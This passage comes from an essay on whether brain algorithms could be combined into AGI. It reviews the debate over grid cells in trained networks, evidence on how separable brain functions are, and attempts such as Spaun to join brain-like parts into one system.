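Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete doubted that path integration was responsible for the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the type of network, the training method and how the output represented position. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but very few developed even one grid-like unit. They concluded that grids appeared only when researchers chose a training target that led to them.

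The most important choice was the shape of the simulated place cells. The networks that reliably grew grids had to predict place cells whose activity dips below zero around the preferred spot. One way to make this shape is to subtract a wide bump from a narrow one. Suppose the widths are 1 and 2 and both bumps have the same total weight. Breaking the result into waves gives

strength(k) = e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

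for a wave of length 2π/k. The strength is zero for endlessly long waves and almost zero for very short ones. It peaks at k ≈ 0.96, a wavelength of about 6.5. A network with limited capacity does best to represent the strongest wavelength, and waves of that length running in three directions add up to a triangular grid. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength to 13. A simple bump has no peak like this, because its longest waves are the strongest.

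The width chosen for the target largely determines the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues also found this in their trained networks, almost all of which formed only one grid module. Real place cells don't have the dip used in these targets, and their firing fields vary in size and often have several preferred spots. When the team gave the targets this variety, the networks still tracked position but the grids disappeared.

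Sorscher's group at Stanford, whose earlier networks were among those criticised, replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022). They said their published theory already predicted which networks would develop grid cells and which would not. Their later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), still listed as a main finding that networks trained to path-integrate develop hexagonal grid cells if their units can't have negative activity.

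Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory describes the training targets, not path integration. Networks with no movement signal can also develop grids if they train on the same targets. Networks often failed to develop grids within the range where the theory predicts them, and changing only the random starting point could determine whether grids appeared. Sorscher's group had also released a more complicated network, similar to DeepMind's, that produced square grids from simple bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these grids disappeared when they reduced dropout or changed the learning rate, although the network still tracked position well.

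The two sides disagree more about how to describe what the networks do than about what they do, and both accept that the training target matters a great deal. A separate preprint, *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), also reports that path-integrating networks don't always learn triangular grids. It addresses this by requiring equal movements to change the network's activity by equal amounts. The objection is strongest against DeepMind's result, since Sorscher's group had itself reported that the units in DeepMind's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

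As with the comparisons in vision, a network can predict brain recordings well without computing in the same way as the brain. One study found that path-integrating networks predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these networks lack several basic features of the grid system. They suspect that the networks did well because their activity varied in many independent ways, which gives the fitting procedure more patterns to combine, and they found that prediction scores rose with this variety.

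### What theorists now agree on

Dorrell and Whittington say the field has largely settled on why the brain uses grid cells. The cells encode position precisely, in a way that supports path integration and that neurons can plausibly implement, with low firing rates that are never negative. According to their review, networks trained under all of these requirements robustly develop grid cells. This is compatible with the results from the 11,000 networks, most of which had to track position without the other requirements. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a similar list of requirements, and some of them later trained networks that developed several grid modules without place-cell targets. Dorrell and Whittington have a stake in their conclusion, because Dorrell's theory is one of the two they credit with explaining several grid modules.

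They don't think the need for careful settings refutes the trained networks, because the brain could use those settings. They consider the dip in the simulated place cells a bigger problem, since nobody has observed it in real ones.

They also describe a mismatch that matters more for convergence. In standard trained networks, units with band-like patterns seem to do the path integration, and the networks can keep track of position without their grid units. No trained network has reproduced the brain's circuit, in which cells tuned to both position and direction move the bump of activity. The networks have therefore learned something like the brain's code for position, but not the brain's method for updating it.

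Even the match between the networks' code and the brain's is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because the researchers knew about grid cells when they chose the networks' constraints. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly improbable that such networks would have led researchers to predict grid cells before their discovery. By contrast, the distributional theory of dopamine predicted differences between neurons that neuroscientists had overlooked.

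### What engineers have reused

The clearest reuse of the brain's circuit for position is older than DeepMind's work. Michael Milford and Gordon Wyeth built RatSLAM, a mapping system for robots that tracks position with a continuous attractor network and corrects it when the camera view matches a familiar scene. In 2008 they reported that it had mapped a suburb from a 66-kilometre drive, using one camera. They designed the network's wiring by hand instead of training it. RatSLAM shows that the algorithm works outside the brain, but most robots and self-driving cars use statistical methods that estimate a position and its uncertainty directly.

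Engineers have little reason to copy the attractor for path integration alone. A computer can store a position as a few numbers and update each one with

new x = x + (speed in the x direction) × time

A robot can store its position in 32-bit numbers, each of which can take over 4 billion values and doesn't drift while the robot stands still. The brain needs a clever code because it has to store position precisely in noisy cells that each carry only a rough signal. In Marr's scheme, the brain and the robot face the same computational problem, but their hardware favours different algorithms.

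The code itself is more useful as an input to neural networks, which often handle raw coordinates badly. Suppose a network has to tell apart two shops 50 metres from each other in a region 100 kilometres wide. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1, the shops differ by only 0.0005. A wave with a length of 200 metres separates them by a quarter of a cycle. In 2020 Gengchen Mai and colleagues used this idea in Space2Vec, which turns a location x into

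cos(2π·x·a/λ) and sin(2π·x·a/λ)

for several wavelengths λ and three directions a, set 120° apart. The three directions come from a mathematical account of grid cells, because three such waves add up to a triangular grid. A trained network then turns the numbers into whatever the task needs. Space2Vec did better than several standard methods at predicting what kind of business is at a location, and at identifying animals in photos from both the picture and the place where someone took it.

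Engineers did reuse something from the brain here, but it was only a format for positions, without path integration or an attractor. Later encodings have moved away from the triangular pattern. Mai's group developed Sphere2Vec to avoid the distortions of flat maps, and others have used spherical harmonics, a standard set of waves on a globe. The use of several wavelengths has lasted, but the transformer had already used them in 2017 to label the positions of words, without reference to grid cells.

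Many language models now use rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It rotates each pair of numbers in a word's representation by an angle that grows with the word's position, at a different rate for each pair. Moving one word forward rotates each pair by its own fixed amount, just as one step shifts every grid module. Comparing two words then depends on the difference between their angles, which gives the distance between them. This looks like convergence on a useful piece of mathematics, though text has only one dimension and people designed the code rather than training the model to find it.

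### The Tolman–Eichenbaum machine

The Tolman–Eichenbaum machine, published by James Whittington, Timothy Behrens and colleagues in 2020, applies path integration to relationships as well as places. The model keeps one code for its position in a structure and another for what it observes there, and it stores the two together in memory. In a family tree, for example, the "movements" are relations such as parent and brother, so moving to a parent and then to that parent's brother leads to an uncle. Once the model has learned how these relations combine, it can predict who is an uncle in a new family without being given that relationship.

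After training, some of the model's units resemble grid cells and others resemble place cells. However, Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that its designers built in the grid modules, so the model doesn't explain why the brain has them.

In 2022 Whittington, Joseph Warren and Behrens showed that the model's memory works almost the same way as attention in a transformer. Both compare a current pattern q with stored patterns kᵢ and return a weighted mixture of what was stored with them:

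output = Σᵢ wᵢ·vᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

In the brain model, q is the current position code, the kᵢ are codes for places already visited and the vᵢ are the observations made there. If q·k is 3 for one memory and 0 for two others, the first gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 2), or 91%, so the model retrieves mostly the observation from that place. A transformer gains the rest of the model's structure if it uses path integration, computing each position code from the previous one and the latest movement. The team found that this transformer also developed grid-like and place-like units and performed far better than the original model.

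The borrowing here went mostly from AI to neuroscience. Google's researchers designed transformers without the hippocampus in mind, and the neuroscientists used them to improve their model. Ordinary language models don't compute their position codes by path integration, so the result doesn't show that they contain a copy of the hippocampus.

Newer work has used the grid code mainly to model the brain's memory. In 2025 Ila Fiete, a critic of the trained networks, and her colleagues published Vector-HaSH, a model in which grid modules supply a large set of ready-made states to which the hippocampus attaches memories. The model stores a route or a series of events as a list of moves from state to state. It loses detail gradually as it fills up, whereas many simpler memory networks fail suddenly. Vector-HaSH is a theory of the hippocampus, but engineers could also try it as an algorithm.

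DeepMind has put less effort into this kind of work since its 2018 agent. Kim Stachenfeld, a researcher there who has modelled grid cells, discusses the change in Middlebrooks's interview *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2024). She says the company's neuroscientists have largely been "pivoting", partly because larger models and more data bring reliable gains. She describes researchers looking for functions such as search inside a large trained model, instead of building a separate component for each.

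### Grid codes for concepts

If grid cells also organise abstract knowledge, then tracking position may not be a separate function. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Behrens taught people to connect symbols with cartoon birds whose necks and legs varied in length. The two lengths define a flat space, and a bird that changes shape moves through it in some direction θ. A population of grid cells with the same orientation should respond more strongly to movement along the grid's axes, which are 60° apart, so the scanner's signal should follow

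signal = A + B·cos(6(θ − φ))

where φ is the direction of one axis. The signal should be highest at φ, lowest at φ + 30° and highest again at φ + 60°. The researchers found this pattern in the entorhinal cortex and in parts of the prefrontal cortex. The scanner measures blood flow over many thousands of cells, so this is indirect evidence for grid cells. Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues (2017) recorded from cells directly in rats that used a joystick to change the pitch of a tone. Cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, and some of them were place cells or grid cells when the same rats moved around a box.

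Similar patterns in artificial networks are much weaker support. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. Smoothed noise can also look grid-like, so such patterns may be too easy to find to be strong evidence.

Grid cells could be a more valuable component if the brain also uses them for concepts. The circuit would take in a movement through any two-dimensional space and return a label for the new position. But another component would have to specify which two dimensions matter and what counts as a step, just as TD learning needs something else to supply its states. It is also uncertain whether the code extends beyond two dimensions. Dorrell and Whittington report that in animals moving through three-dimensional space, the firing spots of grid cells appear to be scattered without a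 regular lattice. Two dimensions are enough to describe birds that vary only in their necks and legs, but most concepts differ in far more than two ways.

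## How separable brain functions are

The visual system, the TD rule and the grid-cell circuit can each work with a fairly small set of inputs, although some of these are hard to supply. AGI would also need memory, language and reasoning. The oldest evidence on whether such abilities are separate in the brain comes from people who lost one and kept the rest.

### Losing one ability and keeping the rest

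In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events, though his IQ didn't fall. The psychologist Brenda Milner then had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved steadily over three days, although each day he didn't remember trying it before. So the brain can learn a skill without the structures it needs to form lasting memories of practicing it.

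In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman, L.M., who could no longer perceive movement after damage to both sides of the back of her brain. She could still recognise objects and colours. But when she poured tea, the stream looked frozen, and she couldn't tell when to stop.

Face blindness can be selective. After a series of strokes, one man, W.J., could no longer recognise famous faces, yet he took up sheep farming and learned to tell his sheep apart. A loss like this doesn't prove that the brain handles faces separately, because telling faces apart may just be harder than telling a cup from a shoe. If all recognition relied on one pool of tissue, and faces needed 60% of it while objects needed 30%, a patient with half the pool left would recognise objects but not faces, even though no part of the pool was specific to faces.

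On this account, brain damage could never leave a patient able to recognise faces but not objects, so one such patient would refute it. Neuropsychologists call the combination of this case and its opposite, a patient who recognises objects but not faces, a double dissociation. In 1997, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues reported a patient, C.K., who recognised faces normally but could not identify many everyday objects. When he looked at paintings of faces composed of fruit and vegetables, he saw the faces but missed the vegetables.

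Some cases involve abilities much closer to general intelligence. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe damage to the brain's language areas. The men could not reliably work out who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could subtract a smaller number from a larger one or the reverse, and they could do calculations with brackets. Other patients have lost arithmetic but kept language.

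Reasoning looks less divisible. Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues (2010) studied 80 people with brain damage and found that those with more damage to a particular set of frontal and parietal areas did worse at solving unfamiliar problems. Damage elsewhere didn't predict lower scores. These areas are active during many kinds of difficult task, so an engineer might find one large component for reasoning there rather than the many small ones in the catalogue that Marcus and colleagues proposed.

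A double dissociation can occur even when no part of a system is devoted to either function. David Plaut (1995) damaged an artificial network that had learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Damage to one set of connections mainly affected abstract words, while severe damage to another set mainly affected concrete words. The network used both sets for all words, but relied on them to different degrees for each kind.

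Researchers also choose which patients to study. Most strokes damage several abilities at once, and the rare patients who lose only one become famous. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 parable, describes a neuropsychologist who gathers a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and keeps the few that have only a video problem. She finds that they all have damaged video cards. She is right that a computer needs its video card to display a picture, but she still doesn't know how the computer makes one.

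### Face areas

Brain scans of healthy people support the evidence from face blindness. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned 15 people looking at pictures. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces than to everyday objects. A scanner averages over huge numbers of cells, so the patch could have been a mixed population with only a slight overall preference for faces. In 2006 Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues reported recordings from single cells in a similar patch in monkeys. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% strongly preferred faces.

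Electrical stimulation shows that face areas affect what people see. In 2012 Josef Parvizi's team at Stanford passed a small current through electrodes over the face area of a man being assessed for epilepsy surgery. He said the doctor's face had turned into someone else's, while other objects in the room changed little. In a later study by Gerwin Schalk and colleagues, stimulation made a patient see parts of a face on a box and a ball. Stimulating a face patch in monkeys changes their judgements of whether two faces match, but also their judgements of some other objects, particularly ones that look a little like faces.

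Face patches also form a system. When Sebastian Moeller, Freiwald and Tsao stimulated one patch during a brain scan in 2008, the activity spread mainly to the other face patches. In 2017 Le Chang and Tsao went a long way toward describing what the patches represent. They described each face with 50 numbers for its shape and appearance, and found that a cell's response is roughly a weighted sum of them:

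response = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀

Recordings from 205 cells made it possible to reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at, and people could recognise the face from the reconstruction. Representing each face as 50 numbers clearly describes the representation, which is half of Marr's algorithmic level. But it doesn't explain how the brain gets from an image to those numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to write a face recogniser.

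These areas may not have evolved to process faces. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop face patches. In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues trained an artificial network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed largely separate sets of units for the two without being programmed to. Separate functions in an adult brain can therefore be learned content, as Byrnes expects.

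### Signals that turn up nearly everywhere

In damage studies, researchers start with a lost ability and look for the damaged area that caused the loss. Since about 2019, Neuropixels probes, which are thin needles with hundreds of recording sites, have also let researchers record from large parts of a mouse's brain during a single task and see where each kind of signal appears.

In *Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain*, Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2019) recorded from about 30,000 neurons in 42 regions while mice compared two visual patterns and turned a wheel to report which had more contrast. Neurons in nearly every region changed their activity when the mouse was about to move, but neurons that signalled the patterns or the coming choice were in far fewer regions.

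The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories in Europe and the United States, repeated this work on a larger scale. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The probes picked up 621,733 units, of which 75,708 were clearly single neurons. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong turn led to a burst of noise and a short wait.

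| Signal | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Correct or wrong outcome | Nearly all regions |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of the 201 regions analysed |
| Coming choice, left or right | 4% of neurons, in many regions |
| Side of the pattern | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% in any region |

Decoding a signal from an area is weak evidence about what the area does. The mice chose correctly on 81% of trials, so a program given only the mouse's choice could correctly guess the side of the pattern 81% of the time. An area that carries only the choice would then seem to carry visual information too. For the two percentages in the table, Meshulam and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing trials that differed in only one respect. They could not do the same for reward, because a mouse that gets water also licks, and they think licking may account for most of the reward signal.

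Experiments have found that small movements explain much of the widespread activity in the brain. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, filmed mice during a task and found that movements dominated activity across the cortex, especially those the task didn't require. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brain-wide activity*, found signals related to the animal's behaviour even in the visual cortex.

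Signals in the visual cortex about an animal's movements need not interfere with vision. *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (2019), which covers more than 10,000 neurons in this area, reports that a picture adds its own pattern of activity to the ongoing one without interrupting it. The two patterns use different combinations of cells, so another brain area could respond to one without responding to the other. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* describes a simple case in which 47% of the recorded neurons in the visual cortex became active when mice fidgeted, but their responses to pictures stayed the same.

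It is also unclear how far the mouse results apply to people. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* reports recordings from three early visual areas in two macaques as they fidgeted. Most of the apparent effect of movement came from changes in what the monkeys saw. In fruit flies, most neurons track running, but small clusters also have activity of their own. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* suggests that specialised circuits receive information about the larger context in which they work. If that context is only whether the animal is running, an engineer can supply it as one more input.

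### Cells and areas with many jobs

Movement signals that simply add to other signals are easier to separate than the responses of many cells in the prefrontal cortex. These cells respond to particular combinations of things, a property neuroscientists call nonlinear mixed selectivity. Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from 237 neurons in monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and were later tested in one of two ways. Many cells preferred a certain picture only in a certain position in the order or in a certain kind of test.

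Such cells are useful because the areas that read them may do little more than add up weighted signals. Suppose that an animal should act if exactly one of two cues, a and b, is present. Each cue is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the animal acts when w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold t. To act on either cue alone, w₁ and w₂ must each be larger than t. To stay still when there are no cues, t must be at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is also larger than t, and the animal wrongly acts when both cues appear. One extra cell that responds only to the combination solves the problem:

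a + b − 2ab

The exclusive-or of two cues equals 1 for either cue alone and 0 for neither or both. Rigotti and colleagues found that when monkeys made mistakes, the variety of combinations represented in neural activity collapsed, although the pictures could still be decoded.

Mixed selectivity makes it impossible to catalogue cells by assigning each one a single job. This is a small problem for a component made of many such cells, because any artificial network with a hidden layer has units of this kind, and the animal's rule in the example uses two cues to make one decision. It would be a bigger problem if the cells in one area combined signals from every mental function, because the component would then need a very long list of inputs.

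The broadest evidence for such overlap comes from Anderson, whose theory of neural reuse predicts it. In 2010 he collected 1,469 brain-scanning experiments and sorted them into eleven domains, such as vision, emotion, language and mathematics. When he divided the cortex into 66 regions, a typical region was active in nine of the eleven domains. When he divided it into nearly a thousand smaller pieces, a typical piece was still active in more than four.

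Counts like these grow with the number of experiments, even if regions are specialised. Suppose a region serves only one domain, but each experiment from any other domain has a 1% chance of mistakenly reporting activity there. With about 133 experiments per domain, the chance of at least one mistake in a given domain is 1 − 0.99¹³³, or about 74%. With ten other domains, the region would seem to serve about eight in all. Anderson, Pessoa and a colleague later looked at how evenly a region's activity is spread over domains, a measure that a few mistakes affect less. They still found considerable diversity, though regions differed a good deal.

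Averaging across people can also make separate areas appear to overlap, because the same area lies in slightly different places in different brains. In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher located the language areas in each person separately. Most of these areas responded little or not at all when people did arithmetic, held information in mind or listened to music. This fits the evidence from the three men who could calculate but not follow a sentence, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all abstract abilities use the same tissue.

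### Switching areas off

Researchers can test whether an animal uses the signals in a brain area by silencing the area and seeing what changes. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, did this in a task much like the one used in the brain-wide recordings. They used mice whose inhibitory cells respond to light, so a laser aimed at the skull could silence the cortex underneath. On each laser trial, the beam hit one of 52 places across the upper surface of the cortex.

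In mice making choices about visual patterns, activity before a movement was widespread and strongest in the areas for movement and touch, but silencing those areas had only minor effects. Silencing biased choices in only two areas. It cut choices toward the opposite side by 35% in the visual cortex and by 22% in a frontal area, and the mice behaved as if the pattern on that side weren't there. A simple model that added and subtracted activity in these two areas described the choices and predicted the effects of silencing, so the part of the decision that depended on the cortex could be summarized by a few numbers from these areas.

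*Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit* reports a similar result for touch. Of 17 pairs of sites, only two mattered while the mouse was feeling the stimulus: the area that receives signals from the whiskers and a frontal area for planning licks.

These lasers reach only the upper surface of the cortex, while Meshulam and colleagues found some of the strongest choice signals deep in the midbrain and hindbrain. Silencing an area may also have no effect because another area can take over. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) silenced the planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, and its activity soon recovered with help from the other side. When they cut the connection between the two sides, the activity no longer recovered.

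Shutting down a brain area can also make it seem necessary for a function that other areas perform. Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever in a precise rhythm. Temporarily shutting down the motor cortex ruined the performance, but rats that had permanently lost the motor cortex performed normally after a recovery period. The sudden shutdown had probably disturbed other areas that produced the rhythm.

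Some silencing results support Pessoa's view that an area's function depends on its partners. According to *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex*, mice that had learned to report both sights and sounds needed their visual cortex for longer than mice that had learned to report only sights, even though the pictures were the same. An engineer could still copy the visual part if the extra time serves only to send its result to more places. If the visual cortex helps to choose between sight and sound, the component's boundary would have to change.

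### What the wiring shows

Pessoa's 60% figure is based on the number of connections between cortical areas in macaques, not their strength. Nikola Markov, Henry Kennedy and colleagues (2011) measured the strength by injecting cortical areas with a dye that travels back along axons to the cells they come from. On average, 80% of the cells the dye reached lay within the injected area and 15% in neighbouring areas. Only 3% lay in distant areas of the cortex and about 1% below the cortex. By that measure, the cortex is close to what Simon called nearly decomposable.

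A connection with few cells can still matter a great deal. Nearly everything the visual cortex receives from the eyes comes through the small fraction of its inputs that originate below the cortex, and a person without those inputs is blind. This helps engineers, because an essential input can be narrow.

In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of all 139,255 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain and their roughly 50 million synapses. It gives the clearest example so far of a boundary between parts of a brain. About 77,500 of the neurons lie entirely within the optic lobes, which process vision. Only about 8,000 carry signals from the lobes to the central brain, and about 500 carry signals the other way. The central brain has no equally clear boundaries. In a companion study, Albert Lin and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the fly's neurons form a core of highly connected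 cells.

The largest mammalian wiring map that includes recordings of neural activity covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS project published it in 2025, with about 84,000 neurons, 500 million synapses, and recordings from about 75,000 neurons made while the mouse watched videos. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used it to show that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another, both within and between areas. *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders* describes a similar pattern in mouse brain areas for movement and touch, where groups of neurons with the same kind of activity overlap and cross the borders between areas.

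Groups like these might still have narrow interfaces with the rest of the brain. The MICrONS map can't show whether the groups in the visual cortex do, because axons from more distant areas extend outside the mapped cube and nobody can trace them to their source.

### A chip with known parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a system whose parts engineers already understand. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the chip in an early Atari games console and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

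"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing one transistor at a time from a simulated processor and checking whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Those transistors belong to general circuits, such as one that adds two numbers, and a game fails if it needs the damaged circuit to start. A neuroscientist who saw that removing a transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong* might therefore wrongly conclude that the transistor was specific to that game.

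Recording from the chip was no better. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last dot on the screen, as visual neurons do, but none of those that Jonas and Kording displayed had a direct role in setting that brightness. A method that looks for the main patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

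Critics of brain modules could cite this study against the double dissociations, because the chip showed selective losses although none of its parts was devoted to a single game. But the chip does have separate parts, including an arithmetic unit, an instruction decoder and a set of registers that hold numbers, and the standard methods missed most of that structure. If these methods had found overlapping, widespread signals in a brain, someone might have concluded that the brain has no parts. The arithmetic unit would also look unspecialised in a count like Anderson's, because every game uses it.

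Comparing the removal of transistors from a processor to lesion studies is somewhat unfair to lesion studies. Strokes damage millions of cells at once, and Jonas and Kording grant that removing more than single transistors, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. They argue that the choice of task matters more. If the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, removing transistors would have given more meaningful results. A game uses almost every kind of operation, and most things people do probably also use many kinds of computation.

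### Measurements that could settle it

Researchers could measure directly how many outside signals a brain system depends on. They would record a system and the rest of the brain together and try to predict the system's next state from its present state and k outside signals:

next state = f(present state, u₁, …, u_k)

Suppose a system's present state alone predicts 60% of what is predictable about its future activity. If adding three outside signals raises this to 95%, the system has a narrow interface. If it takes 300, the objection that brain functions are too intertwined to separate holds for that system. Silencing or altering the chosen signals would then show whether the system uses them.

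João Semedo and colleagues (2019) recorded from a few dozen to over a hundred neurons at a time in two early visual areas, V1 and V2, of anaesthetised macaques. Activity in V1 varied in many ways, but only two or three combinations of it helped to predict activity in V2. Predicting the activity of other V1 cells took more combinations, so the link between the areas was narrower than the links within V1. However, the monkeys were looking at simple stripes, and predicting V2 activity might have taken more combinations if the pictures had been more varied.

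A harder test of separability is to replace a brain region with a synthetic part. Jonas and Kording describe one standard for understanding a region as knowing its inputs, its outputs and the steps between them well enough to do this. Cochlear implants meet much of this standard for the inner ear. They stimulate the auditory nerve through about 20 electrodes, and many users can follow speech. No one has built a comparable replacement for an area of the cortex.

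Researchers can also test separability in software. Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, left out the rest of the brain and trained the unknown connection strengths to detect motion. The responses of its units matched recordings of real cells from 26 earlier studies. The fly's optic lobe is one of the most self-contained parts of any brain, so success was more likely there than in most other areas. The same test on human reasoning would need a wiring map and recordings of all the frontal and parietal areas that Woolgar and Duncan identified, and nobody has either.

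## Whether separate parts can be joined into one system

Even if neuroscientists had found the brain's algorithms for vision, memory and learning from reward, and each one worked in software by itself, engineers would still have to combine them. The fourth premise of the argument for building AGI from brain algorithms is that this can be done. The argument's supporters have defended this premise less than the others.

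### The interface problem

The parts of a brain develop together, so each one adapts to the form of the signals its neighbours supply. Copies of those parts made by different engineers have not adapted to each other. For example, a vision component might output an object's size plus its distance, and its size minus its distance. For a ball 10 cm wide and 40 cm away, it would output 50 and −30. A grasping component that takes size as its first input and distance as its second would then open the hand 50 cm wide.

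A little arithmetic can easily repair this mismatch, as with the two cells that mixed loudness and brightness. But a converter can't restore information that the vision component has discarded. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues connected several image networks to a language model by training only a simple converter between them, and the language model could then describe pictures. It could usually tell large animals from small ones with any of the image networks, but it was worse at naming the kind of animal when the image network had learned without labels or captions.

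Errors also add up along a chain of fixed parts. If a task takes five steps, each step is 95% reliable and any mistake ruins the result, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of twenty steps succeeds 36% of the time. For a chain of five steps to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to be about 99% reliable. Real systems could do worse, because parts tested only on clean inputs may handle another part's mistakes badly. They could also do better if later parts catch errors. If a check corrected half the mistakes at each step, a chain of five 95% reliable steps would succeed 88% of the time instead of 77%.

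End-to-end training addresses both problems. The vision component learns to produce what the grasping component needs, and the grasping component learns to cope with typical mistakes in vision. But the components may stop doing their original, separate jobs. For example, one component might multiply a sensor reading by 2 to get a distance in centimetres, and the next might multiply that distance by 3 to get a motor command. Multiplying by 1 and then by 6, or by −4 and then by −1.5, gives the same command. The error measured at the output is therefore the same in each case, so nothing keeps the middle number equal to a distance. If that number changes, any other component that reads it as a distance will go wrong. In a large network, one component can also take over some of another's work.

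An engineer who only wants a working AGI might not mind, but nobody can then replace, test or reuse one part without the others, and it becomes hard to tell whether the brain's algorithm still contributes anything.

One compromise is to fix one part and train the rest of the network around it, as Dapello and colleagues did with their model of V1. Another is to train everything together but keep the link between parts narrow. *Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum* (Kumar, Le Cauchois and colleagues, 2026) does this with one recurrent network for the cortex and another for the striatum. The two can exchange only a few noisy numbers, and reinforcement learning trains them as one system. Kumar and colleagues chose this design because a great many cortical axons converge on the striatum. A narrow link limits how far the two networks can merge, though it doesn't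 determine what the few numbers mean.

### Spaun

The broadest attempt to build one system from brain-like parts is Spaun, a model of 2.5 million simulated neurons described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012). It combined six existing models of cognitive abilities, according to *Spaun 2.0*, a thesis by team member Choo. Spaun's only input is a series of small pictures of handwritten or typed characters, and its only output is the movement of a simulated arm that draws.

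The team solved the interface problem by giving all the parts a common format, which they call a semantic pointer. It is a long list of numbers spread over the activity of many neurons. A visual hierarchy compresses each picture into such a list, and a motor hierarchy expands a list into commands for the arm. Working memory uses circular convolution (⊗), the operation in one of the four accounts of variable binding that Marcus and colleagues listed. To remember a 4 followed by a 2, Spaun stores

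memory = FOUR ⊗ P₁ + TWO ⊗ P₂

where P₁ and P₂ stand for the positions in the list. Reversing the operation for P₂ gives a noisy version of TWO, which Spaun matches to a command it already has for drawing a 2. Matching a noisy signal to the nearest known item stops small errors from building up from step to step.

In Spaun, a model of the basal ganglia controls where each part sends its output. The experimenter chooses one of eight tasks by showing Spaun an "A" and a number, and the same circuits perform all eight. Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98% for people. It could also copy a digit in the original handwriting, learn which of three choices gave the most reward, repeat a list, count, answer questions about a list, and work out a rule from examples. When repeating lists, it did best on the first and last items, as people do. In the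 eighth task, it completed patterns such as "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?", with an adjusted score of 88%. People average 89% on comparable items from an intelligence test.

Spaun is good evidence that parts modelled on different brain areas can work together. It is weaker evidence that separately discovered algorithms could be combined, because one team fitted every part to the same format. Spaun also has serious limits, according to Eliasmith. It can't learn a completely new task, represent many concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9, or move its eyes. The team calculated most of its connection strengths in advance, and these change only in the task with rewards. Choo reports that a later version, with about 6.6 million neurons, can do 12 tasks, handle larger colour pictures and follow general instructions. Going from eight tasks to 12 is progress for a brain model, but each extension took engineering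 work, so reaching most of what people can do this way would be slow.

### Many copies of one part

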